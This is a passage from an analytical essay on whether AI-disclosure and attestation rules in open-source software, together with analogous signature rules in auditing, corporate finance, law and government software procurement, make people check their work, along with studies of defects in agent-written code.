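effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If adopters' merge rate fell from 60% to 52% while the others' fell from 60% to 50%, the estimated effect of adoption would be a gain of two percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because the projects under the most pressure are the most likely to adopt a policy. Merge rate is also a poor outcome measure, since many policies direct maintainers to close suspect pull requests with little or no review, which lowers the rate even if submitters change nothing.

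Tools also improved over the same months, so submitters could send better code without reading more of it. Comparing adopters with other projects in the same month controls for this only if both groups use similar tools.

Disclosure rules add another difficulty because they change which work researchers can identify as AI-assisted. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-assisted changes a month, half from careful developers and half from careless ones. If 10% of the careful developers' changes and 30% of the careless developers' changes are faulty, the true fault rate is 20% both before and after the rule.

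| | Careful changes declared | Careless changes declared | Fault rate among declared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| After the rule | 40 | 20 | 17% |

The declared changes appear to have improved by a third, although nobody has checked code more carefully. The rule only led more of the careful developers to declare AI use. If it had mainly led careless developers to do so, AI-assisted work would appear to have got worse.

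Researchers can avoid this by measuring every change to the project, declared or not, but the effect is then harder to detect. If 30% of changes were AI-assisted and a policy cut the fault rate of those changes from 20% to 16%, the project's overall fault rate would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. Few projects handle enough changes for researchers to distinguish a fall that small from chance.

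### Counts of Assisted-by lines in the Linux kernel

The kernel's Assisted-by line gives the clearest record of what happened after one large project required disclosure. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, found 31 commits with the line in the release that introduced the written rule. His message to the kernel mailing list in July and Sasha Levin's figures in the autumn supply later counts:

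| Commits counted | With an Assisted-by line | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, released in April 2026 | 31 of 14,251 | 0.2% |
| Waiting for Linux 7.1 in April | 105 of more than 12,000 | Under 0.9% |
| First release candidate of Linux 7.2, July | 706 | About 5% |
| Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate | About a tenth of 18,533 | About 10% |

The share of commits with a line declaring AI assistance rose roughly 46-fold from Linux 7.0 to 7.3. That share is the proportion of commits that involved AI multiplied by the proportion of those that carry the line, and nobody knows either proportion separately.

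The rise is probably too large to be explained by greater AI use alone. If contributors had declared AI use equally often in both releases, *u* would also have risen 46-fold. Even if AI had assisted every commit in Linux 7.3, it could then have assisted at most about 2% of those in Linux 7.0. That is hard to believe for early 2026, and Corbet wrote in April that many contributors had clearly been leaving the line out. More kernel developers probably started to comply as word of the rule spread. Agents may also have read the kernel's instructions and added the line themselves.

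In July, compliance was still so poor that Corbet argued the kernel should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it. Christian Brauner had started this discussion by writing that most people other than core contributors would not disclose. If he was right, the rule mainly affected developers whom maintainers already knew and whose checking they had the least reason to doubt.

The count also mixes different kinds of work. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* distinguishes AI tools that write code from those that review it and report bugs. Torvalds attributed many of the fixes in an August release candidate to AI review. A developer who fixes a bug that an AI tool found has had help, even if they wrote every line of the fix by hand. TNW adds that a maintainer who cleans up a generated patch need not mention AI.

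### Declarations in other projects

Disclosure also rose in projects without a rule like the kernel's. The blog post *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the software packages that other software depends on most. It counted commits that listed an AI agent as author, listed an AI tool as co-author or in an Assisted-by line, or credited a tool in some other standard way in the message. These commits rose from 0.48% of all commits in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The share of active repositories with at least one such commit rose from 2.4% to 15.4%.

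Most of the increase came in February and March 2026 and was due to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which adds itself as a co-author by default. Commits with its co-author line rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while those naming Cursor rose from 1 to 48 and those naming Copilot from 1 to 2. If developers had generally become more open about using AI, declarations for the other tools should have risen by similar amounts, unless their users switched to Claude Code. The increase mostly reflects more people using a tool that adds the declaration by default.

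An automatic declaration is usually accurate and may help a reviewer. But the developer did not have to decide anything, or even notice the line, so the declaration is not evidence that they have read the code or accept responsibility for it.

Ten repositories supplied 40.8% of all the marked commits, and more than four-fifths of the active repositories had none all year. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, 6.84% of commits had a marker, the highest share of any large group. Excluding the repositories run by Microsoft's own organisations lowers that share to 0.88%.

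Whether the kernel's rule appears to have worked depends on the comparison group. In early July, the kernel's 5% was about the same as the share across the critical packages, although most of those projects probably had no disclosure rule. However, the same blog post also examined fifteen large projects that the analyst firm RedMonk had selected, deliberately favouring C, the kernel's main language. Only 1.05% of their commits had a marker in the first half of 2026, so the kernel's share was nearly five times as high.

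The results also depend on which markers are counted. At go-git, a library for working with repositories, 269 of 731 commits had some kind of marker, but only 12 would have counted under RedMonk's narrower definition. A project that switched from one form of credit to another could therefore appear far more or less open even if its developers' honesty had not changed.

*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* also looked for less standard admissions of AI use, drawing on more than 250,000 repositories and finding 1,292 admissions in 156 of them. This shows that developers sometimes volunteer that they used AI, but it is little help in estimating how often they withhold it, because nobody knows how many of the other repositories contained AI-written code.

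Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, searched for the names of AI tools and found 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025. The paper reports that AI was used in 95.2% of them and that 29.5% explicitly credited it. The search method makes both figures misleading as measures of how often developers use AI or disclose it. Nearly two-thirds of the commits only mention a tool, and some of these add support for Copilot to a program, which a person may have written unaided. The search would also miss commits by developers who used AI without mentioning it.

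In Kraishan's more useful comparison between tools, developers explicitly credited AI in 80.5% of the commits that named Claude, but in 9.0% of those that named Copilot. This again suggests that a tool's default setting strongly affects disclosure, although the difference may also reflect the different contexts in which people mention the two products.

### Reasons for not declaring AI use

Some developers who do not declare AI-generated code have checked it thoroughly. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (2025) combined an analysis of 613 pieces of code declared as AI-generated with a survey of practitioners. Respondents who did not declare such code mainly said that they had modified it extensively, or that they saw using AI as no different from getting help from documentation or an online forum.

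A developer who has rewritten most of an agent's output has probably read it, and may understand it better than someone who accepted the first version and left the automatic credit in place. Among changes that involved AI, developers could therefore have checked the undeclared ones more than the declared ones. A maintainer who treats disclosure as a sign of diligence could then wrongly assume that the declared changes were checked more.

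Other developers may not know that a rule applies to them. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) points to vague thresholds in policies that require disclosure. Oh My Zsh, a popular set of add-ons for the command line, asks contributors to mention AI if they used it "meaningfully", and Docusaurus, a website builder, asks for disclosure when a "significant portion" of the code is AI-generated. Someone who used AI to plan a change and then typed the code themselves could reasonably decide that these rules do or do not apply. Researchers would also struggle to decide whether that person had complied.

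A contributor who expects a declared patch to get lower priority, as the kernel's guidelines allow, also has a reason not to disclose AI use. That reason is strongest for newcomers, who already have trouble getting attention for their patches. A responsibility clause does not create this incentive if it applies equally to code that people wrote themselves.

### Whether submitters check more

Code rarely proves that a signer skipped the checks they certified, because careful programmers also overlook bugs. Fabricated evidence is a clearer sign. Afroz and colleagues quote an open-source mentor who received AI-generated "screenshots" of an interface that did not exist. Anyone who had run the program would have known they were false.

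The academic equivalent is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. An author who tried to open it would have found out, so an invented reference is strong evidence that nobody checked it, even if the authors certified that they had reviewed the paper's contents. It doesn't show that they failed to read the rest, and co-authors may each have assumed that another was responsible for the references.

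A before-and-after study of journals would have almost no period to examine in which authors used tools like ChatGPT without a rule, because publishers adopted their main rules within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Comparing journals that adopted the rules at different times, or worded them differently, would be more informative. The most relevant comparison would be between journals that make authors certify that they reviewed AI output and journals that only ask them to disclose AI use.

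Estimating how many authors fail to disclose AI requires software that recognises AI-written prose, and the software's mistakes have to be taken into account. If it flags a share *f* of papers, correctly flags a share *s* of those with AI-written text and wrongly flags a share *e* of the rest, the estimated true share is:

*u* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

Suppose a detector flags 20% of 10,000 papers and 100 papers disclose AI use. If the detector catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 2% of other papers, about 2,045 papers used AI and 5% of them disclosed it. If the detector wrongly flags 10%, the estimate falls to 1,250 papers and the disclosure rate rises to 8%. Even an error this large doesn't change the conclusion that most authors who used AI failed to disclose it. Detector error might change a comparison between two journals, because a detector that more often mistakes one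 field's or one country's writing for AI output could show a difference where none exists. Detector results also don't show whether an author read the text before submitting it.

Invented references are easier to verify, but automatic searches for them produce many false alarms. A genuine reference may be missing from a database because it is an old book, has a misspelt title or appeared under a different name before publication. Suppose 200 of 100,000 references are invented. A program that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones would produce 1,188 warnings, only 190 of them correct, so a person has to look up every flagged reference before accusing anyone.

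If invented references became rarer after a journal introduced a certification, authors might be checking their work more, or they might only be running the same kind of program before they submit. Running the program would still improve the papers, but it would not show that authors had read the cited works to confirm that they support the papers' claims.

Security reports offer a similar test in software, since a reported flaw usually either exists or does not. The data-transfer tool cURL ended its six-year bug bounty programme in January 2026. Afroz and colleagues recount that AI-generated reports had pushed the share of valid submissions from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. Many people were evidently sending reports they had not confirmed, and the rewards encouraged this because senders could earn money and risked little if a report was false. If a project added an attestation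 and removed its rewards at the same time, it would be hard to tell how much the attestation contributed to a later rise in valid reports.

### Whether reviewers look harder

Kraishan's study is one of the few to measure how other people respond to disclosure. Commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than others in the sample. The comments stayed neutral in tone.

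The result is weak evidence that reviewers treat disclosure as a reason to ask for an explanation. Fewer than a quarter of the commits could be linked to a pull request with any record of discussion. The comparison group consisted mostly of commits that only mentioned AI tools, so the two groups differed in more than their openness about AI. Commits with an explicit credit may also have contained more code that needed explaining. Kraishan found that the choice of tool predicted the response 20 to 30 times better than explicit credit did.

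A more detailed disclosure may not help reviewers further. In the kernel debate, Mark Brown, a kernel developer, recalled that tool names were meant to help developers assess patches, but Brauner dismissed that use. Corbet remembered two other aims, which were to identify commits that a copyright ruling might affect and to trace security flaws typical of a particular model. Both concern problems discovered after a patch is merged, and neither requires the reviewer to look more closely beforehand.

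Linux's commit records could help test the effect on independent reviewers. Corbet found that 54% of commits in Linux 7.0 had a Reviewed-by line and 9.4% had a Tested-by line. Researchers could compare these shares for patches with and without an Assisted-by line. Only 31 patches in Linux 7.0 had an Assisted-by line, so the estimate for that group would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The first release candidate of Linux 7.2 had 706 such patches, which would reduce the margin to about four points. A difference could still reflect patch size or the habits of particular maintainers.

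Researchers could also study the kernel's decision to drop the Assisted-by line while keeping the duty to review. If reviewers had relied on the line to decide which patches needed more attention, the share of patches with a Reviewed-by line or the number of review rounds might change after the line was dropped. Researchers would have to measure this across all patches, since they could no longer identify the AI-assisted ones. The comparison could test the effect of disclosure but not of the submitter's certification, because every kernel patch carried a sign-off both before and after the change.

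## Whether required signatures changed work in other professions

Some professions began requiring a named signature on a known date, so researchers can compare the people affected by the rule with people it didn't cover. The best evidence of this kind comes from auditing, where a British signature rule may have improved audits but similar Dutch and American rules made little measurable difference.

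### Audit partners

An engagement partner is the senior member of an accounting firm who leads the audit of a company's accounts. The UK began requiring these partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared UK audits just before and just after the change, using companies in the United States and other European countries as comparison groups.

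Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the company's accounts. One common measure is discretionary accruals, the gap between a company's actual accruals and the normal level predicted by a statistical model. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet moved as cash, such as a sale that the customer hasn't paid for. Researchers treat a large gap as a sign that managers have manipulated profits and the auditor has let them.

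After the rule took effect, discretionary accruals at UK companies fell by 4.1% of a company's assets relative to the comparison group. Audit fees rose, which could mean that partners did more work or that they charged more for the personal risk of signing.

Other studies of the same rule had conflicting results. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared UK companies with those in four European markets that already required signatures, and found that discretionary accruals rose. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) used a similar comparison group (France, Germany and the Netherlands) and found a benefit, with more analysts following UK companies after the change. The rule took effect during the financial crisis, which hit countries at different times and with different severity, so the choice of comparison countries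 could greatly affect the result.

In the Netherlands, Blay and colleagues (2014) studied a similar signature rule and detected no substantial change in audit quality.

The American rule was weaker. In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, suggested that signing would make partners feel more accountable. Accounting firms objected that partners already answered to their firms, the regulator and the courts. After six years of argument, the PCAOB (2015) adopted a rule under which partners still sign only the firm's name. The firm names the partner on a separate form, up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in an official filing.

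*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers the first year of this rule and shares an author, Chan Li, with the British study. A simple before-and-after comparison suggested that discretionary accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts had both fallen. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) also found a significant increase in audit quality in the first year.

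Cunningham and her co-authors then checked whether the same improvement had occurred at companies where the rule changed nothing. One comparison group was large companies that had already named their audit partner in public records of their annual meetings. Another was companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule began. Relative to these groups, eight of the nine measures of quality showed no significant improvement. The exception was how promptly companies recognised bad news in their earnings.

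The study was precise enough to rule out a large effect on discretionary accruals. The 95% confidence interval for the change, relative to the companies that had already named their partners, ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Even the largest fall in that range was less than half the British estimate. Accruals did fall for some riskier clients, such as those with weak internal controls, but Cunningham and colleagues tested eleven characteristics of clients and auditors against several measures, so a few significant results would be likely by chance.

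The American and British results may differ because the UK required partners to sign, while the US only required that they be named on a form. American partners also had more reason to be careful before the rule, because they faced PCAOB inspections and the threat of class-action lawsuits, and the UK did not allow such lawsuits. Naming them may therefore have added little, as with the professional pilots in the simulator experiments. Archival data can't separate these explanations.

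Deng, Kim and Ye use an economic model to offer another explanation. Once clients can see who led each audit, a partner may cut fees aggressively to advance their career. An open-source contributor who wants a public record of merged patches has a similar motive to put volume ahead of care.

### Executives under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In June 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act soon extended certification to all listed companies.

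*Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) reports that more than 95% of the companies facing the main deadline, 14 August, certified their financial statements on time. The rest were all in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicised accounting problems. Certification therefore exposed few bad companies that investors did not already know about.

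Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found no significant change in share prices when companies certified or failed to certify. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said in Yeager's *FSU researcher* (2007). Banks were an exception. Hirtle studied 40 bank holding companies and estimated that certification raised their share prices by 0.85% to 1%. Outsiders find a bank's loans and trading positions hard to value, so investors may have learned more from a bank's sworn statement than from another company's. By analogy, a maintainer should learn more from a stranger's sign-off than from a regular contributor's, provided that careless strangers are less willing to sign than careful ones.

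Share prices show what investors learned from the signatures, not whether executives checked their accounts more carefully. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act and found that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence on cause was weak. The Act applied to nearly all large listed companies at once, leaving few comparable companies outside it. It also created the PCAOB and tightened the rules for auditors, so an improvement can't be credited to the signature alone.

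Some executives may have switched from one way of manipulating profits to another. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that manipulation through accruals declined after the Act while "real" earnings management increased. This means changing a company's operations to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives who do this can still truthfully certify the accounts, because the accounts can be accurate.

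Later work only partly supports this account. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, confirmed many of the conclusions but found that the trends depended on some choices in the analysis. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* found that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, but accrual manipulation later returned to its old level. If that is right, a study covering only the first year or two after a software project adopts an attestation could overstate the attestation's lasting effect.

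The strongest causal evidence on the Act concerns inspection. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent error and theft, and an outside auditor to examine them. Companies worth less than $75 million did not have to comply at first. In a study that Coates and Srinivasan review, Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and below that threshold in 2004. Companies above it had significantly lower discretionary accruals, and their audit fees rose by 86%. Executives in both groups had to certify their accounts, so certification cannot explain the difference. The result applies only to companies near the threshold, but it suggests that inspection improved accounts that executives already had to certify.

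Enforcement of the signature itself has been light. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) notes that the SEC can act against negligent as well as deliberate false certification, but usually adds the charge to an existing fraud case. Prosecutors have also found the criminal penalties hard to use. In a prominent early test, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, despite guilty pleas from several financial executives. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* describes the verdict as a crushing defeat for prosecutors.

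### Lawyers and invented citations

Since long before AI, Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules has made American lawyers vouch for their research. Anyone who signs a court filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. A lawyer who files an AI-written brief without looking up its cases therefore breaks that promise, even if the court has no rule about AI.

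In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In May 2023, while the case was still pending in a New York court, the Texas federal judge Brantley Starr introduced a separate AI certificate. Lawyers appearing before him had to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of their filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against print sources or traditional legal databases. Other judges issued their own orders, some requiring only disclosure. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a similar certificate for all its filings but dropped it in 2024.

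The rules are still changing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state rule that requires filings to include a verification that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Anyone with a legal database can check that statement, but only the lawyer knows whether the inquiry behind a brief was reasonable.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known count of failures, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which lists court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false AI-generated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026)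 counts the American decisions that involved a lawyer: 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, sees the growing number of falsehoods in documents signed by lawyers as a sign that something is wrong with the profession. Pfefferkorn notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Both are right that signatures have not stopped invented citations, but the rising count can't show whether signatures reduce them.

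The number of decisions depends on how many filings lawyers write with AI (*N*), the share of those that still contain an invented citation when filed (*r*), and the chance that a court notices and writes about it (*d*):

decisions = *N* × *r* × *d*

Between 2024 and 2025, the American count for lawyers rose about 15-fold. If AI-assisted filings had increased fivefold and courts had become three times as likely to notice a fake citation, the count would have risen that much even if lawyers checked as carefully as before. If the number of filings multiplied by the chance of detection had instead risen 30-fold, lawyers would have halved their error rate. Nobody has measured either factor well enough to tell which scenario is closer to the truth. The database also grows when people report older decisions, and it omits false citations that no court noticed.

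A better test would compare filings before judges in the same courthouse who do and don't require an AI certificate. Federal courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so the lawyers in the two groups should otherwise be similar. Researchers would need to check the citations in both groups' filings themselves, because a judge who requires a certificate may also look harder for fakes. They would also need many thousands of filings, since most contain no invented cases.

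The database does show that some people with a great deal to lose still fail to check. Among the 50 latest decisions in a copy that Charlotin published in May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. Courts imposed financial penalties in nine of the lawyers' cases and in none of the self-represented cases. Most of the penalties were a few thousand dollars or less, but the highest was $17,200. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another case, in which an Alabama lawyer had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

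Some of these lawyers may have thought they had checked. In three of the 18 cases, the tools named were products of established legal research companies, LexisNexis and CoCounsel, rather than general chatbots. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer who uses one AI system to check another's citations can sign in good faith without opening any of the cited cases.

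Courts could also check the citations directly. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combine several tracking efforts to find more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and propose automatic verification. A program that looked up every citation would catch many invented cases whatever the lawyer had signed, but it would have more trouble detecting that a brief misrepresents a real case.

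### Experiments on signing and honesty oaths

For almost a decade, many psychologists and government agencies believed that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. The claim came from Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), who reported two laboratory experiments and a field experiment with a car insurance company. Customers who signed at the top supposedly reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

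When the original researchers and two colleagues tried to repeat the result, they found no benefit from signing first in five related experiments with 4,559 participants in total, or in a closer replication of one of the laboratory experiments with 1,235 (Kristal, Whillans et al., 2020). In 2021 the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

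The failed replication was mainly about where people sign, so it doesn't show that signatures are useless. But it removes a popular reason to think that moving an attestation to the top of a pull request form would by itself make contributors more honest. Telling contributors early that maintainers will question them could still help.

In a much larger experiment, Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested whether promising to be honest makes people more honest. They had 21,506 people in the UK and the US earn money in a game and then report their income for tax. Some made no promise, and the rest took one of 21 honesty oaths that researchers had proposed. Ten of the oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, while the other eleven had no clear effect. The most effective oath nearly halved evasion.

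All the participants played the same game, so the differences came from the oaths. Neither experts nor lay people could predict which oath would work best, and a project that writes its own attestation probably couldn't either without testing it. More specific wording is a sensible place to start, because a statement like "I ran the new tests and read every changed file" at least makes clear what would count as a lie, unlike "I take full responsibility".

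But the tax game measured honesty about a fact that participants already knew. A programmer who skims an agent's patch, finds nothing wrong and signs that they reviewed it may be sincere. An oath could stop people from lying about a review they skipped without making superficial reviews more thorough.

### Software suppliers to the US government

The US government has tried attestations for software on a much larger scale than any open-source project. In 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to following secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the standard form in March 2024. The producer's chief executive, or someone authorised to bind the company, had to sign it, and a knowingly false statement could lead to prosecution.

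The form covered how a company developed software, not whether a person had reviewed each change. Signers attested, for example, that the company built its software in secure environments, kept records of where its components came from and used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. Agencies could ask for supporting documents, and a company could submit an assessment by an approved outside assessor instead of attesting itself. Open-source software that an agency downloaded directly for free was exempt, so volunteers did not have to sign.

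In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter system, in which suppliers would also submit evidence and the government would check a sample of attestations. President Trump cancelled those additions in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the general requirement, arguing that it was burdensome and unproven and had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies now decide what assurance they need from suppliers and may still use the attestation form.

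The withdrawal was a policy decision and does not show that the attestations failed. The requirement lasted less than two years after the form appeared, and the government never ran the planned checks that might have shown how many attestations were accurate. Comparing security flaws before and after the requirement would also have been difficult, because AI tools were making flaws much easier to find over the same period.

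### Which conditions apply to a volunteer signing a patch

The professions differ from open source in what signers can lose, who inspects their work, how often they deal with the same people, and how many signers there are.

| Signer | What they can lose | Who inspects the work | Repeated dealings | Number of signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit partner | Licence and career | The firm and the regulator | Same clients and regulator for years | One per audit |
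| Chief executive | Job, and in theory liberty | Outside auditors | Every quarter | Two per company, with the finance chief |
| Lawyer | Licence, money and reputation | Opposing lawyers and judges | Often the same courts | Over a million in the US |
| Regular contributor | Standing in the project, perhaps a job | Maintainers and automated tests | Frequent | A limited group per project |
| One-time contributor | Almost nothing | A maintainer with time to spare | None | Anyone with an account |

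The threat of losing a licence doesn't apply to volunteers. A project can ban an account, but the person can open another or contribute elsewhere. Employees who submit patches for their job are closer to licensed professionals if their employer cares about the quality of their work.

Software projects can inspect signed work as other professions do only if they have the people or tools for it. A lawyer's opponent has a strong motive to find an invented case and can look it up in minutes. Nobody is paid to oppose a patch, and finding a subtle bug in one can take longer than writing it did. A working reproducer or a test that fails without the patch makes checking it more like looking up a citation. Random checks would also help, for the same reason that audit regulators inspect only a selection of audits.

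Regular contributors also deal with the same maintainers repeatedly. Torvalds designed the kernel's sign-off around chains of people who already knew one another, and a maintainer who has merged someone's work for years can remember which patches caused trouble. Because that relationship existed before the signature, an AI attestation may add as little for these contributors as the naming rule did for American audit partners.

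The small number of signers is easier to reproduce. The PCAOB's form lets anyone see all the public companies a partner audits, so one bad audit can cast doubt on the others. Git, the software most projects use to store their history, already records who signed each commit, and a project could link later bug fixes to the people who signed for the faulty code. That record would grow quickly for a regular contributor. For newcomers, a project could require an established contributor to co-sign the first few patches. Each patch would then have the backing of someone with a reputation at stake, but co-signing would take up that person's time.

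## Defects in AI-written code after review

If attestations make submitters check more carefully, fewer defects should survive in merged code. In studies of merged code, agent code needed fixing somewhat more often than human code, but developers didn't rewrite it any sooner. These studies compare AI-written code with human-written code, or code from before and after a team adopted agents, but none compares attested changes with unattested ones.

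### Follow-up fixes

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset and 5,044 human ones, all from repositories with at least 500 stars. The agents were the 2025 versions of Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

The researchers looked for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, were merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. They then used a language model to classify whether each one corrected a fault in the original change. A researcher checked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that 54 were genuine.

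In the months covered by both groups, 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.7%) had a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%). Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The raw difference is about one extra fix per 75 merges. Both rates are probably too low, because the method misses slower fixes and fixes that touch only other files.

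A fix also requires someone to notice the fault and decide to correct it. The agent that wrote the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent code. When an agent can produce a fix in minutes, people may correct small faults they would otherwise leave alone. Some submitters may also read the code carefully only after merging it. An attestation that got them to read it carefully before merging would reduce follow-up fixes.

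### How long agent code lasts

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the worry that agent code is disposable. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until the end of 2025. They counted a line as surviving until someone changed or deleted it. Copilot, Codex and Devin wrote nearly all of the agent code.

With each pull request weighted equally, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had been changed or deleted by the end of the study. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so at any given time agent lines were about 17% less likely to change than human lines in the same repository. When every line is weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominate and the difference is not statistically significant. With pull requests weighted equally, agent and human lines changed at about the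 same rate in the first two weeks, which doesn't support the idea that agent code is disposable.

The reasons for the changes were also similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, a difference that could be due to chance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which described changes to agent code as more distinctly aimed at fixing bugs.

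Agent code can need more fixes without being rewritten sooner, because fixes are counted per pull request and rewriting is measured per line. If someone corrects one line of a 400-line pull request, the whole pull request counts as needing a fix, but only 0.25% of its lines have changed.

How long a line of code survives is a poor measure of review. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript repositories. About a quarter of the lines disappeared when developers deleted the whole file or removed more than twenty of its lines at once, which usually reflects a decision about a feature or module. Only about a fifth ended in small local edits, the kind most likely to correct a mistake. A faulty line can also survive for years because nobody has found the fault.

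### Complexity and warnings

Code can work and still be hard to maintain. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared repositories that adopted coding agents, mostly between April and July 2025, with similar repositories that did not. The study used the analysis tool SonarQube to count warnings about possible problems and to score cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow.

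| Change after adopting agents | No earlier sign of AI tools (401 repositories) | AI code editor already in use (117 repositories) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

In the second group, complexity rose even though developers did not add significantly more code. But complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

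Higher complexity does not necessarily make later work slower or worse. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment with 151 professional developers, in which developers extended code that others had written with or without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in maintainability.

How a team sets up its agents may also matter. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) examined repositories that store instructions for agents alongside their code. After teams began using agents, complexity rose by 26.7% in repositories with more mature instructions and by 52.7% in those with the least mature. Teams that write good instructions are probably more careful in other ways too. A project that adopts an attestation may improve its agent instructions at the same time, which would make the effect of the attestation harder to isolate.

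Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied newer tools in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, using 302,600 AI-authored commits made up to March 2026. They ran automated analysers on the code before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the repository. This doesn't show that AI-written code is worse, because the study doesn't give the same figure for human commits.

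In one of their examples, from Intel's librealsense project, Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined the constant. The error remained for more than three weeks. Anyone who had run that part of the script would have seen it fail, so a submitter who certified that they had tested it would have been wrong.

Keeping pull requests small may reduce defects as much as better attestations would. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that larger pull requests introduced more issues. Differences between agents largely disappeared after adjusting for size.

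### Security changes

Missed defects can do the most harm in security, but the main study of agents' security work measures whether pull requests were accepted, not whether the code was safe. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents from 2025 in the AIDev dataset, including vulnerability fixes, new login or encryption features, and updates to outside software components.

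Projects merged 61.5% of closed security pull requests from the agents, compared with 79.2% of 634 from humans in the same repositories. The agents' security pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for their other pull requests, and received more than twice as many comments.

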